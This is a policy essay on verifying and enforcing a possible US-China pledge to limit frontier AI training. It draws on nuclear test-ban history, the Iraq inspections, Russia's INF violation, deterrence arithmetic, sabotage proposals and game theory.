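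Smith (2020), in *Verification After the New START Treaty*, argues that a nuclear agreement that included China and covered small, mobile weapons would need a higher standard of verification than New START, because such weapons are easier to hide. The same reasoning would seem to apply to AI chips, which are even smaller. But recent American policy has not required perfect verification. Gleason (2024), writing about arms control in space, notes that the United States has accepted verification that lets it detect violations in a timely manner.

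American law requires officials assessing a treaty to assume that the other side may use any method of concealment the text does not forbid. That assumption makes a treaty harder to defend, so negotiators of an AI pledge would have a reason to ban specific methods, such as putting data centers underground or disguising them as factories. A ban would not stop a determined cheat, but a verifier who found a disguised site would have proof of a breach before examining any chips.

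### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three visits a year. The United States, which had wanted about 20 in 1960, now asked for seven. Daley notes that the two sides also disagreed about how the visits would work, and that neither number had come from a technical expert.

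An example shows why experts could not have settled the number of inspections. Suppose the Soviet Union had 20 suspicious tremors a year, one of which was a secret test, and that inspectors would always recognise the test if they visited the right site. Three visits a year would have a 15 percent chance of finding it and seven would have a 35 percent chance, so the Soviets would probably get away with a single test under either proposal. If they tested once a year for ten years, the chance of catching them at least once would be 80 percent with three visits a year and 99 percent with seven. Three might therefore satisfy someone who thought that only a long series of tests could change the military balance, but someone who thought that one test was too many should have rejected both numbers.

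The Soviets kept their number of inspections low because they feared spying. According to a study from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, they regarded inspection without disarmament as close to espionage, while Americans thought promises to disarm were empty gestures without adequate control. Partly because the governments could not agree on a number, the treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests. The Americans who had rejected three inspections feared that the Soviets might test in secret, but under the treaty the Soviets could test underground as often as they liked. The two countries went on to carry out more than a thousand underground tests.

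Another dispute concerned muffled explosions. A bomb that goes off in a large underground cavity pushes more gently on the surrounding rock and so sends out weaker seismic waves. In a 1966 American experiment in a Mississippi salt dome, a cavity weakened the signal by a factor of about 70. At that rate a five-kiloton test might look like one of 70 tons, but a cheat would have to dig a cavity some 85 metres across and hundreds of metres down, dispose of the salt without anyone noticing and prevent radioactive gas from escaping.

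Both sides of the American debate could therefore use the same physics. Opponents of a ban assumed that the Soviets could do all this, and argued that any chance of it ruled out a ban. Supporters stressed how difficult it would be and how much the Soviets would lose if caught. *The Politics of Verification* (1993), an article on limiting nuclear tests, accuses opponents of misrepresenting the uncertainties in American monitoring and then calling them a fatal flaw. It concludes that the main obstacle to tighter limits was that several administrations did not want them.

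The political scientist Nancy Gallagher studied the test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower's presidency to Clinton's. She found that the dominant assumptions about verification in American policy shaped the domestic debate in ways that hindered a stable agreement. Daley draws on her history to argue that what counts as adequate verification is a political settlement. Scientists can work out how big a test would have to be for instruments to detect it, which rules out some claims on both sides, but they can't determine how much risk of a smaller test a country should accept.

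This argument has continued since the Cold War. The United States has accused China of a hidden nuclear test, but the organisation that runs the international monitoring network said it had detected nothing consistent with one at the alleged time and place. The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* points out that concealing a test in a cavity is hard in practice and that such a dispute can strengthen calls for the United States to have options of its own.

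In AI, the counterpart of the muffled explosion is a training run spread over many small sites, or a data center in an old mine. Both are real possibilities. Daley expects opponents of a pledge to cite every such possibility as proof that nobody could verify it. He suggests that experts test evasion methods under assumptions agreed beforehand, disclose who paid for the tests, let others repeat them and publish the margins of error. A panel with security clearances would handle the methods too sensitive to publish. Both camps would then at least have to argue about the same numbers, though officials who distrusted the panel would presumably ignore it.

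### Iraq in 2003

Iraq had to prove that it no longer had banned weapons. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave it a last chance to account for them, and Iraq replied with a declaration of about 12,000 pages saying that it had none left. Inspectors then carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months. They found some missiles that flew farther than the rules allowed and a few empty chemical warheads, but no stockpiles.

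The inspectors could not confirm what had happened to Iraq's old weapons. Iraq said it had destroyed its anthrax and much else in 1991, but it had done so without inspectors present and without good records. About 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, told the Security Council in February 2003 that nobody should jump to the conclusion that this material existed, though he could not rule it out. The American and British governments treated such gaps as evidence of hidden weapons, and they invaded in March.

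Iraq did not have the weapons. American investigators concluded after the war that it had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. Iraqi scientists had dumped some of the anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces and were afraid to admit it.

How much the inspections should have reduced suspicion depended on how likely officials thought a search was to find a stockpile. Suppose an official was 90 percent sure that Iraq had one. If he thought that inspectors had an even chance of finding it, a search that found nothing should have lowered his estimate to 82 percent, and two more independent searches of the same quality should have lowered it to 53 percent. If he thought that Iraq hid things so well that each search had only a 5 percent chance, three searches should have lowered his estimate only to 89 percent. An official who believes that a rival can hide anything will learn almost nothing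 from inspections, and should say so before they are funded.

A state could easily end up in Iraq's position over AI chips. A data center that threw away 40,000 broken chips in 2024 would have had no reason to call in witnesses, and the missing chips would now look like a hidden cluster. MIRI's rule of counting broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction is good for future losses but dangerous for chips that disappeared before the agreement was signed. Negotiators could agree at the start how large a gap in past chip records each side will tolerate, and that a gap alone justifies further questions, such as a demand for sales records, but not a finding of guilt.

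### The case against a deal

David Sacks said that the United States could neither trust China nor verify its promises, and warned that a slowdown would "hand the whole ball game to China", the Associated Press reported. His contrast with the Cold War makes that period sound easier than it was. American officials didn't trust the Soviet Union either, and in 1963 they could not verify a ban on underground nuclear tests, so they signed a treaty covering the tests they could detect.

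Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a research group that favors strong nuclear forces, give fuller reasons. The same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack, with no change that an inspector could count. They say the competition depends on computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, none of which is well suited to inspections or limits. They add that China is behind in several important areas, so slowing everyone down would help it catch up even if it kept its word.

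Dodge and Hochberg's first point is right about what a trained model does. It is less convincing about computing time, because their alternative is to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access. To do that, the United States would have to know where chips go and who rents them, which is much of what a verifier would need to know. Dodge and Hochberg cite smuggling cases as evidence that a treaty would be unenforceable, but those cases are also evidence against their own plan. They could fairly answer that denial needs no Chinese cooperation and is useful even if China gets around some of the controls.

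The record of START contradicts their further claim that past treaties limited what the United States could learn about the weapons covered. When START was about to expire in 2009, Senator Jon Kyl, a Republican often sceptical of arms control, warned that the United States would lose "a significant source of information" about Russian nuclear forces, as Woolf reports.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supports talks with China, but its *AI Dialogue with China* says they must avoid binding commitments and verifiable metrics at all costs. The institute approves of voluntary norms because they don't require either country to hold back while the other carries on. Better monitoring would not remove its objection to binding commitments, because it does not want the United States to be bound at all.

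Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who co-founded Gladstone AI, want China to stop if AI becomes dangerous enough. Jeremie's example of an accident that might bring Trump and Xi to a deal was a month-long power cut affecting 93 million people and killing two million. He told Shapira that a treaty is a non-starter because the verification technology is missing and the Senate would have to ratify it.

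A treaty needs two thirds of the Senate's votes, which is a real obstacle, but it has nothing to do with whether China would cheat. Presidents can also make agreements that are not treaties, as Nixon did in 1972 with an agreement limiting offensive missiles, which Congress approved by ordinary majorities. In July, Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* treated Harris's views as a sign that other China hawks would come to favor agreements once they understood the risks. If Harris is right about the accident, the two presidents would want a deal within weeks, and work on the monitoring equipment that began then would finish years too late.

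### The case that verification could work

MIRI accepts that some chips would escape monitoring under its agreement, and one of its researchers guesses that the total would be between 10,000 and 500,000 H100 equivalents. MIRI gives several reasons for tolerating this. Chips wear out, so the hidden stock should shrink while monitoring continues. A secret project would also need scarce researchers, and the same researcher guesses that algorithms would improve at about a third of the present rate if the leading 500 stopped frontier work. Governments that feared extinction would also threaten severe punishment, which should deter most cheats.

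The low end of that range is tolerable for a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, because 10,000 H100s would need most of a year to reach it. The high end is too large, because 500,000 H100s could perform about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, more than the outside estimate for a frontier model of 2026. MIRI's point about wear is also weaker than it sounds. If a tenth of the hidden chips failed each year while algorithms became three times as efficient, the cluster's effective power would still multiply by 2.7 each year. The leakage is therefore tolerable only if the ban on research works, and that ban is the hardest part of the agreement to check. MIRI cites early evidence that about two thirds of recent innovations took less computing power than 16 H100s provide.

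MIRI would make up for doubtful evidence by putting the burden of proof on the state under inspection, which it calls "verification at gunpoint". A government that could not convince the others it had stopped dangerous work would risk losing its data centers. That threat might well give inspectors more access than any have had before. But Iraq faced much the same demand in 2003 and could not meet it, even though it had no weapons stockpiles to hide.

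The Oxford team is more cautious about what is possible now but more optimistic about the near future. Harack and colleagues find that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, and they forecast that a few years of serious effort would make data-center work verifiable. They are pessimistic about verifying detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons, because no army wants a rival to examine its devices. Their data-center forecast does not contradict Harris, who was talking about the present. Sacks would be wrong only if governments funded the verification effort and it succeeded.

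### Disagreements about facts and about risk

Some of these disputes are about facts that somebody could find out, and others are about how much risk to accept.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What could help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How large a cluster could a state hide? | Fact | Trial searches for hidden sites |
| Can monitoring equipment withstand a hostile state? | Fact | Attacks on prototypes by both sides' experts |
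| How fast will better algorithms shrink a forbidden run? | Fact, but about the future | Better data from developers, and time |
| Would China cheat? | Partly fact | Its conduct under smaller agreements |
| How many false accusations are acceptable? | Risk | A decision by each government |
| Is a flawed pledge better than none? | Mostly risk | A view of how dangerous the race is |

The last question divides these people most, and a rough formula shows why. If a pledge that both sides keep costs nothing,

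highest acceptable chance of undetected cheating = harm from having no pledge ÷ harm from being cheated

Two officials might agree that China is certain to cheat and that monitoring would miss it 34 percent of the time, as in the smelter example. Both rate the harm of being cheated at 100. The first thinks an unrestrained race would be fairly safe and rates its harm at 10, so she will accept at most a 10 percent chance of undetected cheating and refuses to sign. The second rates the harm of a race at 60 and signs. Because they disagree only about how harmful a race would be, better evidence about satellites or chips would not lead them to the same decision unless it changed the 34 percent a great deal.

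Dodge and Hochberg reason like the first official because they see losing the lead as the great danger. MIRI expects a race to end in the same catastrophe as a successful secret project, so for MIRI almost any monitoring that made catastrophe less likely would be worth having. It tolerates hidden chips more because of its view of superintelligence than because it has special confidence in inspectors.

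The formula leaves out one serious argument for a strict standard. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) points out that a government that wrongly believes it has removed a threat will neglect other ways of dealing with it, and that a pledge nobody can check may tempt states to cheat. A weak pledge could then be worse than none, even for someone who greatly fears the race. The danger is smaller if the government keeps up its defenses and spying after signing, as the United States did throughout the Cold War.

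At least one of the factual questions could be answered without China's help. The United States could ask one agency to hide a working cluster of 10,000 chips inside the country and give another agency a year to find it, using only the kinds of evidence it could collect in China. A cluster of that size would be close to the smallest that Clymer's program could find in satellite pictures. The United States ran a test of this kind in 1967 with real and fake nuclear weapons.

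## Responding to cheating so that the pledge holds

Once a government decides that its rival cheated, it has to respond. In "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961), the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that governments were debating how to detect secret nuclear tests but neglecting what to do after detecting one. He had written in a RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), that the risk of detection deters a state only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains.

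Iklé expected little from world opinion, because "memory is so short". He thought sanctions would be hard to sustain, since the injured country might value its other business with the violator more. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) explains that Iklé divided military responses into restorative and punitive measures. Restorative measures put the injured country back where it would have been without the agreement. A cheat who expects nothing worse can reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures leave the cheat worse off than if it had kept its word, but they require the injured country to spend more on defense and accept a more dangerous competition.

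### When cheating pays

Let G be what a state gains from cheating undetected, L what it loses if it is caught in time, and p the chance of catching it in time. Both G and L are measured against keeping the pledge. The cheat expects to gain

(1 − p) × G − p × L

which is negative, so that cheating does not pay, when

p > G ÷ (G + L)

If G is four times L, the chance of detection has to exceed 80 percent.

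| Gain compared with loss | Detection needed |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 33% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times | 80% |
| 20 times | 95% |
| 100 times | 99% |

This is a simpler version of Coe and Vaynman's condition that leaves out the chance that the secret project fails. It also quantifies Iklé's complaint about restorative measures. If the only response is to restore the balance, L is close to zero and detection has to be certain. Five independent checks that together catch a cheat 83 percent of the time would deter cheating if the gain was less than about five times the loss. If the cheat hid its chips in a smelter and cut that figure to 66 percent, the gain would have to be less than about twice the loss.

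A decisive lead in AI could make G enormous. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher designing their own successors. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. The state that owned the copies might then reach what the paper calls a strategic monopoly, with its rivals at its mercy.

Nobody knows whether such a lead is possible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that the leading state would also have to be able to survive its rivals' nuclear retaliation. But G is whatever the cheat believes it to be. If a state's leaders expect AI to bring huge economic growth, a fine that looks crippling today may look trivial compared with the expected gains, and so may a damaged reputation. An aggressive state could then feign restraint and break its pledge once it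 had the advantage. Patell and Guest were asking how the United States could reassure its rivals, but a verifier judging either country faces the same difficulty.

Timing matters as much as the size of the prize, because p counts only detection that leaves time to respond. If a government waits for two alarms, p is the 47 percent chance of detection in the first month of a 100-day run. That chance deters only a cheat whose gain is smaller than its loss. By the time later alarms sound, the cheat may have a finished model and several copies of it.

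If cheating is discovered late, the cheater could still be punished, but it would be a stronger opponent by then. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, models two states racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). As the states come to believe that AGI is near, they expect to have less time to punish cheating, so verification becomes less effective. Sytsma and Moon therefore recommend arrangements that tie each state's position after AGI to its conduct before it. One such arrangement might promise each state a share of the benefits that it would forfeit by cheating, though it is hard to see who could enforce this against a state that had reached AGI first.

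### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The case of Russia's 9M729 ground-launched cruise missile shows how slowly governments can move from suspicion to response. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) gives most of the dates.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | Russia probably begins developing the missile |
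| 2008 | The United States notices activity that worries it |
| Late 2011 | The administration begins to tell members of Congress |
| 2013 | American officials raise the matter with Russia |
| July 2014 | The United States publicly accuses Russia of a violation |
| December 2016 | Russia apparently deploys the missile |
| December 2018 | NATO foreign ministers endorse the American finding |
| August 2019 | The treaty ends |

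According to the American account, Russia disguised the tests. It first fired the missile well beyond the treaty's lower limit of 500 km, but from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. Then it fired the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Each test could pass as legal, but together they let Russia develop a banned weapon. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the United States could not demand one.

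Russia denied for more than four years that the missile existed, and the U.S. State Department's *Russia's Violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) counts more than 30 approaches to Russian officials. After Washington published the missile's Russian name in late 2017, Moscow admitted it existed but said it flew less than 480 km. In January 2019 Russian diplomats reportedly offered to demonstrate its range if the Americans showed that their missile-defense launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and insisted that Russia destroy the system. Russia then put the missile's canister on display, but American and NATO officials stayed away, objecting that seeing the canister would not let them determine the missile's range.

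The allies were also slow to commit themselves. NATO did not say until July 2018 that Russia appeared to be in violation, and its factsheet dates Washington's first approach to Moscow to July 2014, not 2013 (NATO, 2019). Roberts had noticed the same reluctance in earlier disputes. Allies had come to doubt Washington's evidence after the Reagan administration failed to prove that the Soviet Union was using toxins in Asia, and some found it more convenient to argue about evidence than to act on it.

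The American response was mostly restorative. The United States imposed economic measures on firms that had worked on the 9M729 missile, began research on a similar missile of its own, and then left the treaty, which freed both sides to build such weapons. Russia kept the 9M729. Jim Mattis, the defense secretary, had said in 2017 that the violation gave Russia no significant military advantage, which helps explain the lack of urgency.

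Eleven years passed between the first suspicion and the end of the treaty, enough time for 40 consecutive training runs of 100 days each. Even the treaty's six-month notice period for withdrawal would be longer than one run. The OPCW was no faster with Syria, which it questioned for a decade. Two governments that signed an AI pledge would therefore have to agree beforehand on what each could do in the first week after an alarm.

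### Inspections, suspension and trade

The mildest response is to ask for more inspections. This works well when the evidence of cheating is doubtful, because an honest state loses little by agreeing and a refusal is some evidence of cheating. But it is almost useless as a penalty, because a state that expects only closer inspection if caught would lose one project and could start another.

The injured state can also suspend its own side of the bargain. If China trained a model above the ceiling, the United States would do the same. The United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power and could turn a collapsed pledge into a race that China would probably lose, so its threat should deter China more than the same threat from China would deter the United States. Carrying out the threat, however, would mean doing what the pledge was meant to prevent. If a government stops observing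 the ceiling but leaves the inspectors in place, both sides can still see how far the breach has gone. Russia did something closer to the reverse with New START, offering to observe the limits after the inspections had stopped.

A country can punish cheating by restricting trade instead of building more dangerous AI. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to pace its AI development if that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. They propose the threat as a way to get a pledge signed, but it could also help enforce one if chips, chipmaking tools and rented computing power flowed to China only while it complied.

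Recent history gives Beijing some reason to doubt such a threat. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* (2026) reports that Trump backed down from his 2025 trade war after China retaliated effectively. China's retaliation included export controls on rare earth minerals, and it has roughly 70 percent of the world's supply, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reported that by the end of 2025 the administration was holding back new export controls that would have punished Chinese cyberespionage, for fear of upsetting the trade truce. It might be just as unwilling to risk a truce over an ambiguous power reading.

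The threat has some credibility because Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen summit. But Bessent had pushed for that step for months, and the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reported that the delay gave China months to obtain chips through indirect channels.

Throttling also stops working as a threat once the supply has already been cut off. Restrictions push China to make its own chips, too. Global Times' *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'* (2026) says China will respond to outside constraints by strengthening its capacity for independent innovation, and each chip Huawei makes reduces the leverage of American ones. Rented computing power would be the best thing to throttle because the owner can switch it off the same day, but the new American rules restrict its rental.

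### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a much harsher deterrent, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each state threatens to sabotage any rival project that seems to be heading for dominance. Responses would escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centers and finally attacks on things unrelated to AI. They think states will behave like this anyway, and that the danger comes from doing it without rules. So they want each side to explain in advance how it would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and admit inspectors so that sites that only serve customers can be spared.

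Sabotage differs from a trade penalty because it would destroy what the cheat hoped to gain. If it always worked, a cheat caught in time would be left with nothing. But Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state which gives up its project and a state whose project is wrecked have lost the same thing, so a state may as well try. This is the same reasoning as Iklé's "tails we're even." Hendrycks and Khoja, who quote the objection, reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined state. The threat would make the riskiest methods less attractive and force the state to spend money on protection, and a state that pressed on regardless would reveal its intentions. That is a fair answer, but slowing a state down is less than the standoff that *Superintelligence Strategy* had promised.

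MIRI doubts that sabotage would slow a rival's AI development much. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI developers can also resume from the last good saved copy of a model. In the war games that MIRI's analyst had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both kept building AI, but more slowly. Slowing a state down will not deter it if it expects to dominate the world eventually, so the saboteur would have to threaten wider punishment, which is more likely to start a war.

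The critics are most persuasive on red lines. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves by small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AIs would design the next generation. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks such a project could succeed in days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it would take months to years.

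They also argue that a vague line can deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure, without saying how severe it would have to be, and no rival has tested them. But a crossed line would be harder to detect with AI than with an attack that took down the power grid, because AI's share of a laboratory's work rises month by month inside a building that the rival cannot enter.

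A pledge would make threats to punish cheating more believable, because both sides would already have accepted its ceiling on training compute. It would not make every threat believable, though. If the ceiling were 10^26 FLOP, no Chinese leader would expect a missile strike over a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

Sabotage might also provoke retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point to the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy review, which by their account allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja blame this danger, like poor visibility, on the race itself, and say that agreed escalation ladders would reduce misunderstanding. Still, a state that has said it is ready to attack data centers will find it harder to get inspectors into them. MIRI also finds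 the argument circular, because MAIM's threat is supposed to win access for inspectors, but a state needs to know what its rival is doing before it can make the threat credible.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes dropping all threats of attack and relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Whether restraint can hold without threats depends on what each side thinks it would gain by racing.

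### Is restraint rational?

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Other game theorists assume different payoffs and reach different conclusions. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. The two states sabotage each other, although cooperation would have brought the most growth. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes makes the outcome worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes risks that build up for everyone, such as misuse or loss of control.

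Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), prefer the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. Hunting the stag is better for both, but a hunter who expects the other to chase rabbits should chase rabbits too.

An invented example shows what determines which of the two games the states are in. Each state gets 3 if both hold back. A state that races alone gets 10 and its rival gets −10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so its expected result is 0. Any race may also end in a catastrophe in which each side loses 60. The table shows one state's expected result.

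| Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | This state | If the other holds back | If the other races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Holds back | 3 | −12.5 |
| 5% | Races | 6.5 | −3 |
| 20% | Holds back | 3 | −20 |
| 20% | Races | −4 | −12 |

At 5 percent, racing is better whatever the other side does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 10 percent it becomes a stag hunt, in which holding back is best if the other side does too. Even at 20 percent, a state should hold back only if it is at least 53 percent confident that its rival will. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, also argues, without giving numbers, that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is constrained. She proposes building that confidence through shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

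Martin and Kelly's conclusion holds for leaders who think a race is dangerous enough and can check on their rival. It doesn't hold for a leader who puts the risk at 2 percent, and no theorem can prove that estimate wrong.

Verification can preserve restraint even in the less promising case, where the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent. A state that cheats secretly gains 3.5 by racing alone. If the other state catches it in time and races too, the cheat's payoff falls from 3 to −3, a loss of 6. Deterrence then requires only a 37 percent chance of detection. With no risk of catastrophe, the gain would be 7 and the loss 3, so deterrence would require a 70 percent chance. Fear of a shared disaster therefore reduces the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. Sytsma and Moon likewise find that this fear deters some cheating, but that stopping a state that just wants to get there first takes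 detection.

Punishing a cheat by racing also hurts the state that does the punishing, whose payoff falls from 3 to −3. Once that state has stopped the forbidden run, it would do better to forgive the cheat and return to the pledge. A cheat who foresees this will not fear the punishment. The penalty therefore has to be one the injured state would want to carry out, which favors cutting off the cheat's computing power over joining the race.

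### Small pledges first

Washington and Beijing have discussed only modest measures, such as the incident channel and shared testing practices. The Global Times article proposes starting with incident reporting and tests for AI agents that exceed their permissions. The Associated Press wrote in September that such agreements might be superficial but "a possible start to something larger".

Small pledges build an informative record only if a cheat would have found that record hard to fake. Suppose American analysts think there is a 30 percent chance that China would cheat on a serious limit. A promise to report incidents is easy to keep, so a future cheat might keep it 90 percent of the time and an honest state, allowing for mistakes, 95 percent. A year of good behavior then lowers the estimate to 29 percent. If each side instead had to lock up a twentieth of its chips under joint guard, a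 future cheat might comply only half the time. If an honest state still complied 95 percent of the time, compliance would lower the estimate to 18 percent. Even that record would reflect only one government's intentions, and Patell and Guest warn that intentions can change with new leaders or as overwhelming power comes within reach.

A state can also learn from small pledges that breaking them carries little penalty. China bought only 58 percent of the American goods and services it had promised to buy in Trump's first-term trade deal, according to an analysis cited in Semafor's *How real are Trump's China deals?* (2026). Aircraft were among the shortfalls, but the pandemic grounded airlines during that deal, so not all of the shortfall was bad faith. In May 2026 Trump announced another promise of the same kind, saying that China had agreed to buy 200 Boeing planes.

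The better argument for starting small concerns domestic oversight more than trust. Sytsma and Moon point out that a state cannot prove its compliance to a rival if it does not know what its own AI industry is doing. Incident reports, chip registers and data center audits would give each government that information. Because the deal depends on whichever side finds openness more burdensome, they suggest that one rival might even help pay for the other's oversight.

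A country gains less from cheating on a first pledge if the other side can withdraw what it gave in return. If China reported incidents and opened a register, the United States could let it rent computing power for another month and end that access after a breach. A shipment of 100,000 chips would be a poor exchange, because China could keep using them after the pledge failed.
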